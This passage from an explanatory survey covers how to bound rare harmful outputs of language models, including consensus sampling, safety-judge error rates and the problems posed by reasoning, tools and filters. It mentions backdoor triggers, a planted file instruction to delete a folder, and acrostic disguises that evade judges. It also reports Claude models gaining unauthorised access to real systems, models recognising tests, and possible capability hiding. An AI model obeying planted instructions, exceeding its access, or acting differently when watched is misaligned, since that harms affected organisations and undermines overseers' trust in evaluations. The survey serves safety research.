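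Both versions need a model that the developer knows is safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) requires only that enough models in a group are safe, and the developer doesn't need to know which ones. Its program draws a reply from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to release it if several models give it similar probabilities. The program repeats this for up to R rounds and declines to answer if it has released nothing by then. For every prompt and every set of harmful replies, the probability of a harmful reply is at most R times the average for the s safest models, where the developer chooses s.

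For example, suppose two of three models have a harm probability of 10⁻⁹ and the third is always harmful. With s = 2 and R = 10, the combined harm probability is at most 10⁻⁸. This helps against hidden triggers, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in two of the three models. Kalai and colleagues expect it to help less against jailbreaks, since some of these work on many models.

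The program is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same replies. If two safe models share 20 percent of their probability, the program in this example declines at most 35 percent of the time. For long texts from current language models, the shared probability may be so small that the program nearly always declines. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) calls the method impractical and proposes a version that identifies unsafe models as it runs and still keeps an upper bound on risk.

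All these bounds apply to a single request. Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a near access-free model can still reproduce copyrighted text verbatim. In one construction, a user sends a fixed series of prompts, extracts a few bits of the work with each, and then assembles them. In another, a single prompt that describes only the work's ideas is enough to extract the work.

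### Which assistants could use such a bound?

VALID depends on the guide giving harmful text a much lower probability than permitted text. This is plausible for a medical assistant that should not give tax advice, because a guide trained only on medical text is unlikely to generate tax advice. It is much less plausible for harmful medical advice. The guide will probably give similar probabilities to a correct dose and to one ten times too high, because the sentences differ by only one number. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model on topic but probably can't align it.

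Ignoring the prompt creates a related problem. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file tax returns, and a tax assistant's guide would accept it. The assistant could then give the same answer to a question about how often to shower.

A general chatbot needs a guide that can write about chemistry, medicine, computer security and everything else users legitimately ask about. Such a guide would also assign higher probability to dangerous text in those fields, which would weaken the bound. A less capable guide would keep the bound tight, but the system would reject many good answers.

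Developers of general chatbots often rely instead on a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests. Proving that a classifier catches every harmful prompt is also difficult. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) examined three toxicity classifiers with high test scores. They drew a region around the internal representations of known harmful prompts and checked whether each classifier would flag every point inside it. With box-shaped regions, all three classifiers failed to flag some points. Those points may not correspond to any real prompt, but they prevent a proof. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead uses calibration examples to certify the share of attacks that a filter misses, so its guarantee doesn't extend to an attacker who invents a different kind of prompt.

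A bound for every prompt is easiest to achieve when the assistant needs only a small range of replies. If a booking assistant can send only 200 messages, and the judge has labelled all of them harmless, its harm probability is zero for every prompt. VALID allows much more varied replies, but its bound weakens as the guide gives the main model more freedom.

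## What does a certificate leave out?

A bound on harm limits how often the judge flags a reply, so even a sound bound is guaranteed to hold for actual harm only if the judge's labels are right. Nazeri and colleagues take the labels as given, which they describe as standard in this kind of testing. A few wrong labels hardly matter when harm is common, but when it is rare, wrong flags can easily outnumber correct ones.

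### A hundred false alarms for one real harm

Suppose one reply in a million is harmful. The judge catches every harmful reply, but it also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. A million replies will then contain about one harmful reply and 100 false alarms, so about 99 percent of the flagged replies are errors. The test would put the harm probability at 0.000101, about 100 times the true value. In general,

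share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the harm probability, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags.

A tester who knows s and f can solve this equation for p, but needs a very precise value of f. In the example, a 1 percent error in f shifts the result by one in a million, which is as large as p. Measuring f that precisely takes about 10,000 false alarms, and people would have to label about 100 million harmless replies to find them.

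Having a person read the flagged replies takes much less work. A test of 3 million replies would produce about 300 false alarms, which one person can check in a day or two. This removes the false alarms, but it can't find harmful replies that the judge missed.

### How often do safety judges err?

Measured error rates for automated judges are far above one in 10,000. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on about 35,000 replies to harmful requests in Chinese, disguised in 21 ways.

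| Judge | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |

With WildGuard's error rates and a harm probability of one in a million, only about one flagged reply in 135,000 would be harmful.

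The disguises make this a hard test. On undisguised requests, judges disagreed with the reference labels on fewer than 8 percent of replies in 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and type of harm. Other language models produced the reference labels, and experts checked samples of them, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

A judge can be accurate on average and still be unsuited to measuring rare harm. *SARSteer* (2025) compares one judge with human labels on 500 replies from models that accept audio. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies, but it wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous, as well-behaved models often do.

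Two judges can also flag similar numbers of replies but disagree about which ones. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 95.2 percent of 250 replies, and one flagged 21 while the other flagged 19. These figures imply that only 14 replies were flagged by both judges and that they disagreed on 12.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising violence.

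### Searching for whatever the judge flags

In a random sample, false alarms turn up at the rate f. A directed search can collect them much faster, because it keeps looking until the judge flags a reply, whether or not the flag is correct. A single mistake can also make up most of the total, since refusals are usually far more probable than harmful replies. If the true probability of harm is one in a million and the search wrongly counts a refusal that has probability 0.001, the reported lower bound is about 1,000 times the true value.

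Reweighted sampling has a similar weakness. The first altered version of the toy model opens with "No" 5 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, so each "No" has a weight of 18. If an inconsistent judge flags one "No" among 1,000 replies, the estimate rises by 0.018, which is three times the true harm probability.

An attack can collect many false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods on four open models and had people label 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. They rated only 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) One attack, which makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times, looked like the strongest in one comparison but was the weakest after a correction for false alarms.

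Angell and colleagues used this judge with a stricter threshold and no attacks, so their share of false alarms may be lower. People would have to read the flagged replies to find out how much lower.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also tested four other judges on a balanced selection of the labelled replies and found them little better than chance. That probably exaggerates how unreliable judges are in general, because the selection contains only replies that one judge had already flagged, and few clear refusals. But the same data give a good reason not to rely on a panel of judges, which is that the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On replies that all the other judges had labelled wrongly, one judge's accuracy fell from 54 to 17 percent. If judges made mistakes independently, two judges that each wrongly flag one harmless reply in 100 would both flag the same one only once in 10,000 replies,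 but judges that share mistakes would do so much more often.

A search for a lower bound produces a list of flagged replies with their probabilities, and usually a few of them account for most of the total. A person can read those few and remove any that were flagged by mistake. The total probability of the confirmed replies is still a valid lower bound.

### Missed harms make upper bounds too low

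Upper bounds are harder to repair, because the errors are among the replies that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge mislabels "Well yes" as harmless. A complete search of the toy model then gives a harm probability of exactly 0.005, with no unresolved mass. This upper bound is false, even though every step of the calculation is correct, because the true value is 0.0059.

If the tester knows what share of harmful replies the judge flags, they can divide the bound on flagged replies by that share to get a bound on harmful replies. With a judge that flags 23 percent of harmful replies, a bound of one in a million on flagged replies becomes 4.3 in a million on harmful replies.

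This correction assumes that the judge catches the same share of this model's harmful replies as it did in the test, but the two shares may differ greatly. Some of the disguised requests in Yang, Huang and colleagues' test used acrostics, which hide a message in, for example, the first letters of a text's lines. All seven judges caught a smaller share of the unsafe replies to these requests. If a model's rare harmful replies are all of a kind that the judge never recognises, no number of unflagged replies gives a bound on harm.

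A tester who wants an upper bound should therefore prefer a strict judge, because false alarms make the bound higher than necessary but don't make it wrong. The judge Qwen3Guard, for example, can label a reply "disputed". When Yang, Huang and colleagues counted these labels as unsafe instead of safe, the share of unsafe replies it flagged rose from 45 to 60 percent, and the share of safe replies it wrongly flagged rose from 7 to 15 percent.

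### Harm that a short reply does not show

Even a perfect reader can judge only the text the model produced. A length limit may cut a reply off just before the dangerous part or a sentence that would have reversed an earlier one.

A pattern detector like the one Wadhwa and colleagues use can miss flaws in code that show only when the program runs. For instance, a payment program may pass every ordinary test but pay out twice when two requests arrive at the same moment. A judge could run the code, but each run covers only one set of inputs and one order of events.

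The opposite error is also possible. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers counted malicious code as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the code would not work. A bound that uses this definition measures the model's tendency to attempt harmful requests, which can be quite different from the damage its replies could do.

Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who reads it. A dose that is safe for most adults can be dangerous for a person with kidney disease. A judge that reads only the reply can't tell these cases apart, and reading the prompt helps only if the user mentioned the disease. Refusals can be harmful too. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports the company's view that a model fails a user in a suicidal crisis if it just declines to engage. A judge that treats every refusal as harmless would give that model a perfect score.

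### When the model reasons first

Many current models write a long reasoning text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning texts that could come before it:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

A tree search must go through the reasoning before it reaches the answer. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the earlier illustrative figure of half a bit of uncertainty per token, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, typical reasoning texts. BEAVER's limit of 2,500 forward passes would be enough to complete one of them. That text and its answer would together have a probability of around 10⁻³⁰¹, which is a valid lower bound but too small to be useful.

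Sampling still works when a model reasons before it replies, but it takes more computation. For a bound of one in a million with 500-token replies, 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply raise the number of forward passes from 1.5 billion to 7.5 billion.

A tester can also sample the reasoning and search only the answers, as Wadhwa and colleagues did. How well this works depends on where the rarity comes from:

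- If every reasoning text leads to a harmful answer with probability one in a million, 100 texts are enough to find that figure, even though a harmful answer would almost certainly never appear in a sample of that size.
- If one reasoning text in 1,000 ends with a decision to comply and the others always lead to a refusal, the harm probability is about 0.001. A sample of 100 texts has a 90 percent chance of containing no such decision, and the tester would then compute a harm probability of zero.

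The tester can't know in advance which case applies. So after 100 reasoning texts, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3 percent, even with a proof that every answer following those texts is harmless.

### Conversations and tools

A model's probabilities cover only its own side of a conversation. The probability of a whole conversation also includes a factor for each message from the user:

P(conversation) = P(message 1) × P(reply 1 | message 1) × P(message 2 | message 1, reply 1) × …

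The probability of a conversation depends on both the user's questions and the model's replies. The model supplies the probabilities of its replies, but the tester has to get the probabilities of the questions from somewhere else. The statistical certificates for conversations use a program that samples the questions, and that program may behave differently from real users.

When a model uses tools, its input comes from the environment instead of the user. Suppose a model is tidying a folder and opens a file. The probability that it then deletes the whole folder is one in a million if the file is ordinary, but one in five if an attacker has planted an instruction in the file to delete everything.

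| Share of files with a planted instruction | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000021 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.002 |
| all | 0.2 |

The model is the same in every row, and the tester can't determine from its token probabilities which row applies. A cautious tester can use the last row, which assumes the worst possible file. For a model that reads web pages, though, this means finding the worst possible page, which is as hard as finding a bound for every possible prompt.

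The environment can also differ from what everyone involved believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. A harm probability computed for the simulation would not have measured the risk in these runs, because the same commands had different consequences on real systems.

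Anthropic's search for more cases was a large test for rare events. An early search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some runs with internet access, including the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

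Finding four out of four is encouraging but doesn't show that the scan catches nearly everything. If the four were a random sample of all such incidents, the Clopper-Pearson method would put the scan's detection rate above 47 percent with 95 percent confidence. The rate for unknown incidents could be lower still, because incidents people have already found are probably easier to find.

### Who can see the probabilities?

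A tree search that gives an upper bound needs the probability of every possible next token at each step. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, but commercial interfaces often return none, or only those of the few most probable tokens.

A short list of tokens at each step severely limits how low the upper bound on harm can go. If the list covers 99.9 percent of the probability at every step, about 3.1 percent of 32-token replies will contain at least one token that isn't on it. The tester can't follow those replies, so the upper bound can't fall below 3.1 percent. For an upper bound of one in a million, each list would have to cover all but about 3 parts in 100 million of the probability.

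To compute a lower bound, the tester needs the probabilities of only the tokens in the harmful replies, but must know whether the interface reports them before or after it applies temperature and truncation. Using the wrong set would give a bound for a different system.

Outsiders can run into obstacles even with sampling. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models because providers often change or withdraw them without notice, and because submitting harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions. An outsider who wants to send a dangerous request 3 million times therefore probably needs the provider's permission. The provider's own staff can compute whatever they like, but everyone else has to trust their result or negotiate access to check it.

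### From the tested model to the product

People rarely use a bare model. Providers add a system prompt, and some add notes about the user from earlier conversations. If the system prompt includes the date, the full prompt changes every day, even when the user types the same words. Strictly speaking, a certificate for one exact prompt would then cover only that day's prompt. The probability of harm may barely change the next day, but we can't tell that from the certificate.

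Many products also have filters that block some replies. If a filter only replaces blocked replies with a harmless message, an upper bound for the model also holds for the product. A lower bound may not hold, because the filter may block the replies the tester found. If the product instead draws a new reply after each blocked one, the tester has to divide the upper bound by the share of replies that pass, which is 0.8 if the filter blocks 20 percent.

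A tester should not use the same program as filter and judge, because the judge will miss every harmful reply that the filter missed. Suppose the model produces a harmful reply with probability 0.001 and the program recognises 60 percent of harmful replies. Users still receive a harmful reply about 4 times in 10,000 after filtering, but the test reports zero harm.

Filters are often off during tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues disabled them where they could, and the models in Anthropic's four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. This is reasonable for studying a model, but the measured rates may be much higher than the product's. Strict filters also flag harmless requests. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that keeping misses very low in the company's biology filters means a significant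 number of false alarms, enough that biologists joke about it.

A test prompt may also contain clues that it is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models with a high rate of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one might expect them to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. Such tests therefore seem more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how often a failure will occur.

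### What METR could and could not conclude

A dispute over a much broader safety claim shows the limits of test evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. The argument combined tests of what the models could do without being noticed, assessments of their behaviour and descriptions of the company's monitoring. The report acknowledged, among other limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed and that some misbehaviour might appear only in particular contexts.

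In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

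A model that is unable to carry out an attack can't do so in any context, including untested ones, whereas good behaviour in tests is evidence only about similar situations. An argument from limited ability can therefore support a broad claim with fairly few tests, provided the model was not hiding what it could do, but the argument weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could not rerun the tests or examine the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. Anthropic has since announced new arrangements that give independent evaluators more access, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews.
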